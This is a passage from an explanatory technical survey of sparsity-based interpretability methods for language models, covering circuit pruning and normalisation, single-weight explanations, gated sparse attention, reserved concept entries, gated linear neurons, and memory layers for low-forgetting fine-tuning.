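Part of the problem comes from normalisation. Suppose ten nodes each write 0.1 to the direction that favours the right answer, while other nodes write a total of 5 to an unrelated direction. RMSNorm turns the final vector, (1, 5), into (0.28, 1.39). If pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and sets everything else to zero, the vector is (0.1, 0), which becomes (1.41, 0). The circuit keeps a tenth of the original signal, but after normalisation that signal is about five times as large as in the full model.

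To prevent this, Drori recorded each normalisation layer's divisor in the intact model and reused it in the circuit. In the example, the remaining signal would then be only 0.03. Circuits became much larger under this rule, which suggests that the small ones had relied on amplification. The rule made circuits generalise better in a model with 3,072 residual channels but worse in one with 1,024.

Amplification can also distort comparisons between models. Zhang stopped normalisation layers from dividing by less than they would in the intact model. Without this limit, the circuits of the dense and 70%-sparse models matched their models' decisions much less well, while the drop was smaller for the 90%-sparse model. Leaving out the limit therefore made sparse circuits look smaller than they would in a fair comparison. Gao and colleagues used no such limit, so the same effect could explain some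 of their 16-fold difference, although Zhang's models and tasks were very different.

Drori says these results reveal problems with the pruning method, not with weight-sparse training, which might still produce simpler computations that a better search would find. He set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations. Drori thinks using averages may have been more faithful, though it required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. A commenter on his post proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary restores discarded nodes of its choice, trying to make the circuit fail. A circuit that depends on removing nodes that normally cancel would fail this test.

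The bracket circuit has better support than the automatic results because it correctly predicted new errors in the intact model, which a circuit that existed only after pruning would be unlikely to do. The 16-fold figure is an average over circuits that nobody tested in this way.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problems of pruning is to remove only one weight at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* to find out when each weight matters. They tested one of Gao and colleagues' models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's replication, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model.

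The researchers set the sampled weights to zero one at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. They gave the passages for each weight to a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions. Each function is a rule, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'", that uses nearby tokens to predict whether the weight matters at a given position.

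To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight and then restored it only where the rule applied. The recovery is the share of the damage that this undid. They then restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which gave a second share, called the inverse. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, restoring it where the rule applies might reduce the increase to 0.0001, for a recovery of 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A good rule therefore has to cover the positions where the weight matters and exclude the rest. To pass, a rule needed a score of at least 0.75 and could apply to at most half of all positions. A rule that applied to a random half would score about 0.5.

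Choosing the best of 100 rules favours those that scored well by luck, so the researchers tested the chosen rule on new text. Under the strictest standard, its average score on ten new samples had to be at least 0.75 and reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight's. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
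| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models never changed. The ranking is therefore much more certain than any single pass rate.

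Sparse models may have an advantage in this test because each of their weights tends to have a larger effect. A dense model can spread the same computation over many weights, leaving each with an effect too small to describe. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed, and the dense models had few or no weights with such large effects. But effect size doesn't explain the whole difference, since the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

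Looking at single weights also revealed structure that a neuron's activation doesn't show. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model was active on numbers. It had nine nonzero incoming weights, and the rules for them distinguished between one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model appeared to detect verbs of speech. Six of its 20 most influential incoming weights responded to words such as "whispered" and "shouted". Three others lowered its activation on verbs of thought, such as "believed", which might otherwise have activated it.

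Even in the best model, 85% of the sampled nonzero weights failed the strictest standard. Some may have failed only because the rules were too simple. A rule could use the surrounding eight tokens but couldn't easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight involved in closing strings, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, while a rule that also used earlier tokens scored 0.83.

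A rule that passes describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight contributes to the computation. The percentages also cover only MLP weights, although the two circuits that Gao and colleagues explained most fully both depend on attention.

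## Training attention to use few connections

A model with very few nonzero weights can still attend to many tokens. In the bracket circuit, for example, the first attention head reads equally from every token. In December 2025, Draye and colleagues instead limited the connections between tokens by retraining existing language models so that each attention head reads from a few tokens or from none. They later renamed their paper *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*.

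### Why spread-out attention is hard to trace

MLPs process each token separately, so an earlier token can influence a later prediction only through attention. Here, a connection means one head at one token reading from that token or an earlier one.

Ordinary attention never closes a connection completely, because the softmax gives every available token a positive weight. The weights are also a poor guide to which connections matter. A weight of 0.01 on a value of 100 contributes 1 to a head's output, while a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes only 0.09. Ignoring all weights below some threshold can therefore discard connections that the model needs and keep ones that it doesn't, as Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) point out in *SPARTAN*, which describes a transformer that predicts how objects in a scene will move.

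Information can also travel through intermediate tokens. With one head per layer, there are 10 routes from the first token to the tenth in a two-layer model and 167,960 in a 12-layer model. These counts include routes in which the information stays at the same token for one or more layers.

Draye and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small transformers trained to add two-digit numbers. Each has four layers with one head per layer, and both add correctly. The ordinary model spreads information about each digit over all the tokens. The other was trained with a penalty on connections, and its attention resembles the method taught in school. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits to be added. In the second, it receives the carry if there is one. In 47 + 38, the tens digit receives the carry from 7 + 8, but 41 + 38 has no carry, so the connection stays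 closed.

### A switch on every connection

An L1 penalty on the attention weights would have no effect, because they are positive and always add up to 1. A squared L2 penalty would spread attention more evenly, since it is lowest when a head attends equally to everything. Draye and colleagues instead use a method from *SPARTAN* that gives every connection a gate, which is either open (1) or closed (0).

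When token i reads from token j, the head computes a score s, the inner product of i's query and j's key. The gate opens with probability

σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

The head also computes its usual softmax weights from s/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key, and multiplies each weight by the gate. The table shows an example with d = 4.

| Token | Score s | Softmax weight | Probability that the gate opens |
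|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| B | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| C | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If only the first gate opens, the head passes on 0.87 times A's value and nothing from B or C. The head doesn't rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, so it writes nothing when all its gates are closed, which neither a softmax nor a TopK limit allows.

The expected number of open gates is the sum of the probabilities, 1.5 in this example. Gradient descent can reduce it directly, as with the random gates on weights described earlier. The effect of a gate on the predictions is harder to handle because it jumps when the gate opens or closes. To draw a gate, the method takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and opens the gate if

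s + ln(u/(1 − u)) > 0

The gate opens with probability σ(s). The model uses the gate's value of 0 or 1 to make its prediction, but training computes the gradient as if the gate were a smooth function of the same sum, such as a sigmoid. With s = 0.5 and u = 0.3, the sum is −0.35, so the gate is closed. The sigmoid has a slope of 0.24 there, so if opening the connection would help the prediction, training still raises its score. This gradient is approximate, like the substitute gradients described earlier.

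The gates need no new weights because they use the model's existing queries and keys. Adding them disrupts a pretrained model at first, but Draye and colleagues found that the model recovers after a small number of training steps.

### Limiting the loss

Training minimises the expected number of open gates, added up over all layers, subject to a limit on the cross-entropy:

minimise Σₗ E|Aₗ| subject to cross-entropy ≤ τ

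Here |Aₗ| is the number of open gates in layer l, and τ is set to the original model's loss. A multiplier adjusts the pressure to close connections during training, as in the constrained objectives described earlier. When one model's loss suddenly rose after about 100,000 steps, this pressure fell automatically until the model recovered.

A fixed penalty weight would be hard to choose. Lei and colleagues found that a weight that was too high made their model close every connection. The right weight also depends on the size of the model and the length of the text. GPT-2 has about 300,000 possible connections in a passage of 64 tokens, while OLMo-7B, a larger open model, has about 134 million in a passage of 512. Each model's original loss is a natural target, because closing a useless connection shouldn't raise it.

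The target loss still matters. For GPT-2, it was 3.2 nats in the first version of the paper and 3.5 in the training details of a later version, which means about 35% higher perplexity.

A limit on average loss can't protect every ability. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The average rises by only 0.0005 nats, which a tiny improvement on common words could offset. The limit also covers only the kind and length of text used in training, so a model trained on 64-token passages could lose connections that it needs only in longer ones.

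Such losses have occurred with a related method. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrained models to perform one chosen behaviour with fewer connections between their components. The method kept a change only if perplexity on a held-out text sample rose by at most 5%. On WikiText-2, which was not used for this check, perplexity rose by a median of 9%.

### How many connections remained

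Draye and colleagues first retrained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and a Llama 3 model (1 billion). On average, only 0.2–0.3% of the connections stayed open, while the loss remained close to that of the original models. They later extended the method to OLMo-7B, whose loss stayed at its target of 2.29 nats as the number of connections fell.

With 0.3% of its attention connections open, GPT-2 has about 900 in a 64-token passage, or 14 per token across its 144 heads. One connection per head at every token would total over 9,000. The average head therefore has no open connections at about nine tokens out of ten, and some heads appear not to be used at all.

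Retraining took about 14 days, using one H100 GPU for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation. The method isn't designed to make models faster, and each head still has to compute every score to determine which gates open.

Checking whether the right connections remain is easier when the true ones are known, as they were in the simulated scenes Lei and colleagues used. In a version of the game Pong, the connections their sparse model learned differed from the true causal graph by an average of 1.5 edges, compared with 6.4 for an ordinary transformer. In a physics simulation, the figures were 1.2 and 6.3. The sparse model also predicted slightly better in both. The researchers gave the ordinary transformer one advantage by using the attention threshold that best matched its connections to the true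 graph.

There is no such graph for ordinary text. An open connection also doesn't by itself show what information passed through it, because by the middle layers the vector at the position of "Mary" may contain information from many other words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested this on three text classification tasks in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* They found that internal representations were only weakly related to the input words at the same positions, whether or not attention was sparse.

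### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues then tested whether sparse attention also led to smaller circuits. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to", where the answer is "John". In another, it had to continue "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" with a later year. The researchers ranked attention heads by copying each head's activations between prompts with different answers and measuring the effect on the output, then kept the highest-ranked heads and froze the rest.

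On single prompts, the sparse versions of GPT-2 and Llama needed about a third as many heads as the originals to reproduce 90% of the preference for the right answer. The researchers also estimated how much each edge between two heads contributed. The sparse models needed 50–100 times fewer edges to account for 90% of the total contribution on single prompts, and 20–50 times fewer when scores were averaged over many prompts. Senthil Kumar gives the largest reduction in the renamed paper as 97 times.

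Having fewer heads explains part of this reduction. A third as many heads form about a ninth as many pairs, so the number of edges would fall about ninefold if both circuits had the same average number of edges per pair. The remaining reduction, a factor of about 6 to 11, would come from fewer edges per pair.

The later experiments added longer prompts and a task about documenting Python functions. The sparse models had smaller circuits in these experiments too, except that sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original when heads were ranked by their average importance across all the prompts about years. Draye and colleagues suggest that the sparse model may use different circuits for different prompts, which would make each prediction easier to explain but the task as a whole harder.

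The benefit may also depend on the architecture. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared six models and found that circuits were spread out in those with standard multi-head attention but concentrated in one or two heads in those with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, so the results of Draye and colleagues suggest that sparse training can simplify circuits even in such models.

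To find out what the remaining connections carry, Draye and colleagues fitted cross-layer transcoders to sparse GPT-2 and traced how it completes 'The opposite of "large" is "'. A few heads at the last position read almost exclusively from the position of "large", where features for size and opposition were active. The researchers interpret these heads as moving the information to the last position and turning "large" into "small". Pruning reduced the trace from 459 features to 82. About 82% of the traced influence passed through the transcoders' features and the rest through their errors. The feature labels are approximate, since one feature in the "opposite" group responds most strongly to "wider".

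### What happened to the removed connections

The connections that closed may have carried nothing useful, or only information that the model also received through other connections. Retraining may also have moved their function to other parts of the model.

Many of these connections could have been useless. In an ordinary head the weights must add up to 1, so the head has to read from something even when it has nothing to contribute, whereas a gated head can output nothing. But the weaker connections in the original models were useful as a group. When Draye and colleagues kept only the strongest few weights in each head, without retraining, predictions became much worse. Some of this damage may have occurred because the heads' outputs became smaller. If a head keeps one connection with weight 0.3 and drops the rest, its output may shrink to a size that later layers never received in training.

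*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) found redundant paths between GPT-2's heads in the task with two names. Wang and colleagues had earlier assigned roles to 26 heads in that task, including eight backups that mainly take over when researchers disable the three main heads that copy the name. After Senthil Kumar's retraining, the circuit kept all three main heads but only five of the backups. Without backups, disabling a head shows more of what it contributes, but the model is less able to compensate for damage.

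Draye and colleagues conclude that much of attention's computation is redundant, but their training was also long enough for the models to develop new ways of doing the same work. It updated all of GPT-2's weights over at least 20 billion tokens, and OLMo's attention and MLP weights over at least 3 billion. An MLP can learn to infer more from what a single connection delivers, although it can't fetch information from another token. Each connection in GPT-2 carries 64 numbers, so a few could carry information previously spread over many. Because the head counts leave the MLPs intact, a circuit could look smaller simply because the MLPs are doing more.

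The objective for language models counts only the connections within each layer, so it could encourage indirect routes. If five tokens each need information from ten earlier ones, reading it directly takes 50 connections. If one token in between gathers the information and the five read from that token, 15 are enough, but this mixes ten sources in one vector. *SPARTAN* discourages indirect routes by counting paths through all layers, including indirect ones. By that count, the direct arrangement has 50 paths between different tokens and the indirect one has 65.

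Training gates with their own parameters while keeping the model's weights fixed would be one way to separate redundancy from new computation. Any connections that could then close without raising the loss would have been unnecessary in the original model. Senthil Kumar ran a similar control by repeating the circuit search without updating the weights. The circuits were larger than those found with weight updates in 29 of 32 combinations of task and model, by an average factor of 7.4, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. The retrained circuits still resembled the original mechanism. In the task with two names, 17 of the 24 heads that remained were among the 26 with known roles.

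Researchers could test whether the MLPs take over work from attention by retraining only the attention layers and checking whether as many connections close at the same loss. If far fewer closed, changes in the MLPs would explain much of the original result.

Researchers can also try to explain a model without changing it, by training a sparse replacement for each attention layer, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* to separate behaviours that ordinary heads mix together. They call this mixing attention superposition. In the replacement layers, they found cleaner versions of known behaviours, such as continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Like a transcoder, though, a replacement layer can reproduce the original layer's output without computing it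 in the same way.

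## Training that decides where information is stored

Limits on activations, weights or attention restrict how much of a model is used, but researchers still have to search for the parts that represent a particular concept. Other training methods use sparsity to store some information in a known place. The designer can choose that place in advance or let it be determined by a gate or lookup that researchers can inspect.

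### Reserving entries for chosen concepts

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (February 2026), Ye and Cui reserved 16 of the 3,072 residual stream entries in Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and divided them among five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each entry was meant to have a fixed positive value if the text required knowledge of its concept and zero otherwise. A text about "the world's most popular domestic pet" counted as a dog text even if it never used the word "dog".

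They fine-tuned all the model's weights on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text, in two stages. In the first, the training code wrote the correct values into the 16 entries at every layer, so the model could learn to use the flags before it had to compute them. In the second, the model had to produce the flags itself, and the loss was

cross-entropy + λ · (average of (h − target)²)

where h is the value of a reserved entry. The average covers all the reserved entries and layers, but only the tokens of the assistant's reply. λ increased gradually. Making a flag small doesn't satisfy this loss when its concept is present, because that moves the flag away from its target.

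After training, the flags were reliable from the fifth layer onwards. They also switched on correctly while the model read the user's question, where the loss did not apply.

### Does the model rely on the flags?

The model could have written correct flags but relied only on its own representations in the other 3,056 entries. To test this, Ye and Cui overwrote the flags at every layer while the model was writing. Given the prompt "Tell me a funny story", the model wrote about a dog when they forced on the flags for animals and dogs. When they forced the animal flag on and the dog flag off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel.

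In a harder case, the question was "What's your favorite animal?" with the animal flag off and the food flag on, and the model changed the subject to cooking. This suggests that the flags can outweigh information from the prompt, but the only evidence is example completions, with no success rate.

The second test used linear probes at layer 10. The table compares probes on the whole residual stream of the original model with probes on only the unreserved entries of the fine-tuned model.

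| Concept | Original model, all entries | Fine-tuned model, unreserved entries |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Average accuracy for the five flagged concepts fell from 82.3% to 71.9%, while accuracy for finance barely changed. Less information about the flagged concepts was therefore readable outside the flags in the fine-tuned model, but some remained, especially about programming. Deleting this remaining information while keeping the flags would test whether the model still uses it.

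Ye and Cui explain the result by arguing that once a flag reliably supplies a concept, training removes the second copy because it takes up space the model could use for something else. In support, they report that reserving more entries makes predictions worse. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 11.04 for the baseline to 11.16 with 16 reserved entries, 12.04 with 64 and 12.22 with 128.

The first training stage suggests a simpler reason for the dependence. Each label described a whole text, so the supplied flags revealed what a reply would be about before the model had read it. The prompt "Tell me a funny story" doesn't indicate whether a dog will appear, so a model could predict the story better by using the flags, and cross-entropy rewarded using them directly. Once later layers did so, the old copies would have mattered less to the loss, and further training could have eroded those copies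 even if space wasn't scarce. Repeating the experiment without the first stage would help separate the two explanations.

### Keeping other concepts out

Training can put a concept in a known place, but other concepts can still use that place. Selective regularisation, which adds loss terms only for examples with a particular label, has shown this in very small models. In the post *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, fixing only the position of red in a network trained on colours also influenced where other colours settled, with similar colours nearby.

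Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained autoencoders that compress a colour into a vector z of four or five entries, rescaled to length 1. For examples labelled red, they added the penalty

1 − z · v

where v is a chosen direction, here the first axis. The penalty is 0 when z points along v and 2 when it points the opposite way. Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples had the label. Another term pushed all the vectors apart so that they didn't bunch together.

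Fraser and Wielopolski then set the weights into and out of the first entry to zero. The squared error for red rose from 0 to 0.33, about what a random colour would give. The error for cyan, the opposite of red, also rose, by 0.34. The network had evidently represented red and cyan as opposite directions along the same axis, like the paired features in the toy model of superposition.

To reserve the entry for red, they added terms that pushed every example away from it, while the anchor still pulled labelled examples towards it. Deleting the entry then raised the error for red by 0.34 and did not change the error for cyan. This network was the most selective of those with the best trade-offs among 60 training runs. Other runs separated red less cleanly.

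The flags in Phi-3-Mini have a similar safeguard, because their loss pushes them towards zero on texts without the concept. This loss requires labels for every text, whereas the colour networks needed labels for fewer than one example in a thousand. Both methods work only for concepts someone has thought of in advance.

### Letting a gate choose the neurons

A gate can choose locations without any labels. In June 2026, Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced every MLP in a transformer with a large pool of neurons and a gate that selects a few of them for each token. If x is the layer's input, the output is

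Σ gᵢ (wᵢ · x) vᵢ

where wᵢ holds neuron i's incoming weights, vᵢ its outgoing weights and gᵢ its gate value. The sum covers only the selected neurons. Each layer has 16 separate pools, called channels, and the gate selects eight neurons from each, so at most 128 neurons are active.

Scoring every neuron separately would take a lot of computation, so the gate computes two short lists of scores instead. Each neuron's score is the sum of one entry from each list, so two lists of 100 entries provide scores for 10,000 neurons. The eight highest-scoring neurons must use entries from the top eight of each list, so the gate needs to compare only 64 sums to find them. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters are active on each token.

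The neurons have no activation function such as ReLU, so once the gate has set its values, the layer multiplies x by a single matrix. The layer is still nonlinear because both the selected neurons and their gate values depend on x. For example, if x is a single number and a selected neuron has gᵢ = x and wᵢ = 1, its output is proportional to x².

Leaving out the activation function improved predictions considerably. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity was 18.19 without one, 20.64 with SiLU, 20.84 with GeLU and 21.09 with ReLU. Schug concludes that the gate provides enough nonlinearity, which explains why the activation function is unnecessary but not why adding one makes predictions worse.

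A likely reason is that the activation function wastes some of the few neurons the gate selects. If wᵢ · x is negative, ReLU sets the neuron's output to zero, even though the neuron takes up one of the gate's eight places. A linear neuron can use the negative value to write in the opposite direction. The order of the results fits this explanation, since SiLU passes on slightly more of a negative value than GeLU does, and ReLU passes on none.

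Schug also compared feed-forward layers at equal compute, using four budgets of up to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The gated linear neurons gave lower perplexity than ordinary dense MLPs and were competitive with mixture-of-experts layers. However, layers that use the same number of operations can take different amounts of time to run on a GPU.

### From clusters of neurons to facts

The gate values show exactly which neurons processed a token and how strongly the gate weighted them. Schug compared these values in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, the children's stories that Korznikov and colleagues also used. Tokens with similar roles often had similar gate values. Punctuation marks clustered, as did forms of "to be", and names lay near pronouns.

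For the word "dog" in a new sentence, the most similar records came from other tokens for dogs and from words such as "bunny" and "kitten". This could mean that a group of neurons handles animals, or that it responds to the introduction of a character, whatever kind of animal it is. The second reading is possible because most of these words appeared in phrases such as "there was a little dog", and the model predicted "named" as a likely next word.

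To test whether the selected neurons affect factual recall, Schug collected pairs such as "turtle" and "slow" from the stories. Schug then ran the model on "The turtle was" using the gate values from a prompt about a different noun, and measured how far this shifted the difference between the two adjectives' scores. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the difference fully matches the other prompt's. For example, if the difference is 4 for the original prompt, −2 for the other prompt and 2.5 for the altered run, the effect is (2.5 − 4)/(−2 − 4) = 0.25.

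The effects were moderate, and they were larger when Schug changed the gates at the noun than at the last word, which suggests that the model retrieves the adjective when it processes the noun. Changing all the layers had a much larger effect than changing any one of them. Schug points out that the token embeddings may also hold some of these facts. The neurons in the altered run still received a vector that came from "turtle", which could have limited the effect.

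This test changed all the selected neurons at a position, so it doesn't show that one semantic cluster stores one fact. Swapping the gate values of one cluster at a time would test that more directly.

### Feed-forward blocks as key-value memories

An ordinary MLP already works somewhat like a memory. We can treat each neuron's incoming weights as a key that the input may match, and its outgoing weights as the value that the neuron then adds to the output.

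Some methods for editing facts apply this idea to the whole block. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods find the vector of neuron activations that a subject produces, calculate an output that would make the model state the new fact, and change the output matrix so that it maps the vector to that output.

The same picture shows why learning one thing can damage another. Suppose that a new fact produces the activation vector a, and that the loss would fall if the block's output moved in direction d. A gradient step of size η on the output matrix moves the output for the new fact by

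η(a · a)d

but it also moves the output for an old text with activations b by

η(a · b)d

The unwanted change therefore depends on the overlap a · b. It resembles the interference between features with overlapping directions, but comes from an update. In a dense block, most neurons have nonzero activations on most texts, so the overlap is rarely exactly zero. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that changing any weight in such a block can affect every future input.

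### Memory layers

A memory layer makes the key-value lookup explicit and sparse. It computes a query from the token's vector, finds the k keys with the largest inner products with that query, and turns those scores into weights with a softmax. It then adds up the corresponding values:

y = Σ sᵢ vᵢ

Here sᵢ is the softmax weight of slot i, which is zero for slots outside the top k. These steps are similar to attention, except that a memory layer's keys and values are weights learned in training instead of being computed from the text being read. In newer memory layers, a gate based on the input then rescales the entries of y before a final matrix multiplication.

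*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced the two-list scoring method that Schug's gate also uses. A 12-layer transformer with one memory layer outperformed a 24-layer model and ran twice as fast. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to 128 billion memory parameters. In a 373-million-parameter base transformer, replacing three MLPs with lookups into a shared memory raised the TriviaQA score from 17.7 to 28.1, compared with 19.9 for a mixture of experts with more parameters. Replacing more than three MLPs made the model worse, so the lookups could not fully replace the dense blocks.

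### Choosing which slots to update

Fine-tuning a model on new data often makes it worse at what it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, October 2025) aims to reduce forgetting by updating only a few slots of a memory layer. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers replaced one MLP with a memory of about a million slots. Each of the memory's four heads reads 32 slots per token.

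Sparse reading already reduces overlap, but some slots are useful for almost any text. Suppose the model reads three slots with weights (0.7, 0.3, 0) for a new fact and (0, 0.1, 0.9) for an old text. Their overlap is 0.03, all from the second slot. If training updates only the first slot, what the model reads for the old text doesn't change, while the new fact still gets 0.49/0.58, or 84%, of the change it would get from updating all three.

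To find slots like the first one, Lin and colleagues use TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words characteristic of a document. The score of slot i is

(share of the batch's reads that go to slot i) · ln((B + 1)/(nᵢ + 1))

where B is the number of batches of ordinary web text used for comparison, here 1,000, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that read the slot. A slot that receives 2% of the reads but appears in every comparison batch scores 0.02 · ln 1 = 0. A slot with only 0.1% of the reads that appears in nine comparison batches scores 0.001 · ln 100.1 = 0.0046, so it ranks higher.

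Training then changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots (500 per batch in the main experiment on facts) and keeps the keys and the rest of the model fixed. If the model reads none of the updated slots for a given text, it processes that text exactly as before.

### How much the models forget

Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one after another, using paraphrases of each fact as a batch. They then tested the models on Natural Questions, a different set of factual questions, and scored the answers by how well their words matched those of the correct answers. The comparison included LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them.

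Teaching the model new facts lowered its score on Natural Questions by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the facts at least as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods. LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but its matrices still affect every token. Forgetting therefore depends less on the number of trainable parameters than on how many other texts use them.

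Comparisons within the memory model support the overlap explanation. Updating every slot that a batch read caused more forgetting without improving learning much. Updating the most frequently read slots, without considering the comparison text, also caused more forgetting. Full fine-tuning of the memory model damaged it severely, so the architecture alone doesn't prevent forgetting.

The choice of optimiser also contributed to the results. The main experiments used plain gradient descent for sparse updates and AdamW for the other two methods. Sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all three methods used AdamW, but plain gradient descent improved their results further. AdamW's momentum and weight decay can change a value even when its current gradient is zero, which may weaken the benefit of selecting slots.

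Low overlap also becomes harder to maintain as a model learns more. Storing a thousand facts in 500 slots each could change up to half of the million slots. The method therefore depends on both a large memory and choosing slots that the model seldom reads, or gives little weight, when it processes other texts.

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) later found a less favourable trade-off in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They added memory layers alongside three MLPs in an existing Qwen model with half a billion parameters, trained the new layers on general conversations, then fine-tuned on multiple-choice medical questions.

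| Method | Medical questions | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

Sparse memory fine-tuning caused almost no forgetting, but it improved the medical score only about half as much as LoRA did. It could therefore have forgotten less partly because it learned less. The result in the table came from choosing slots by comparing how often each was read on the batch and on the background text. Choosing them by TF-IDF instead raised accuracy on the medical questions only to 34.6%. Replacing the MLPs with memory layers made forgetting much worse, because the model lost what those MLPs had stored.

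### Finding a fact in the memory

Because everything else stays frozen, a newly learned fact has to be in the updated slots, though it may be spread across several. For each fact, Lin and colleagues found the slots that the question and all the training paraphrases had in common, typically 100–500. Updating far fewer was often enough to learn the answer. For a question about a swimmer's ban, 477 slots were shared, but updating 25 was enough.

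Cai and colleagues tested more directly whether the model uses a fact's updates. They worked with a newer kind of memory that looks up vectors by the last few tokens of the text. One example is Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Fixed hash functions turn the tokens into slot numbers, so the text itself determines which slots the model reads. A learned gate controls how much of the retrieved content the model adds to the residual stream.

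After making 2,000 factual edits to the memory of another model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, Cai and colleagues switched off the updates for one fact at a time. The model mostly stopped giving the new answer for that fact, almost as if they had switched off all the updates. Switching off an equal number of unrelated updates had no effect. For about 2% of new paraphrases, the model read none of the fact's updated slots, and these paraphrases accounted for half of the cases where the edit failed to carry over to a new wording.

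They also found that over 92% of new errors on unrelated questions occurred when those questions read updated slots. The overlap explanation predicts this, but how strongly the result supports it depends on how many unaffected questions also read updated slots. To reduce the problem, their method penalises changes to slots for short or common phrases, which many texts use.

### Who picks the location

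| Method | Who picks the location | Is the information used there? | Is it also elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept flags | The designer | Changing the flags changed the topic in chosen examples | Yes, probes can still partly read the concepts |
| Gated linear neurons | A learned gate | Changing the gate values had a moderate effect on recall | Probably, including in the embeddings |
| Sparse memory updates | A lookup and a rule for choosing slots | Switching off a fact's updates removed the new answer in a related memory | A new fact can't be, but older knowledge can |

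When designers choose where information is stored, each location is easy to interpret from the start, but this works only for concepts that have labels. A gate or lookup can organise unlabelled information, but researchers then have to work out what each location holds.

The last column matters most when the aim is to remove information. Switching off a memory update removes a new fact because the rest of the model never learned it. The old version of that fact remains, and in the experiment by Cai and colleagues the model tended to prefer the old answer again. Knowledge from pretraining is harder to confine because it could be stored in any of the weights. Deleting it reliably would require training that puts it in a known place and keeps it out of the rest of the model.
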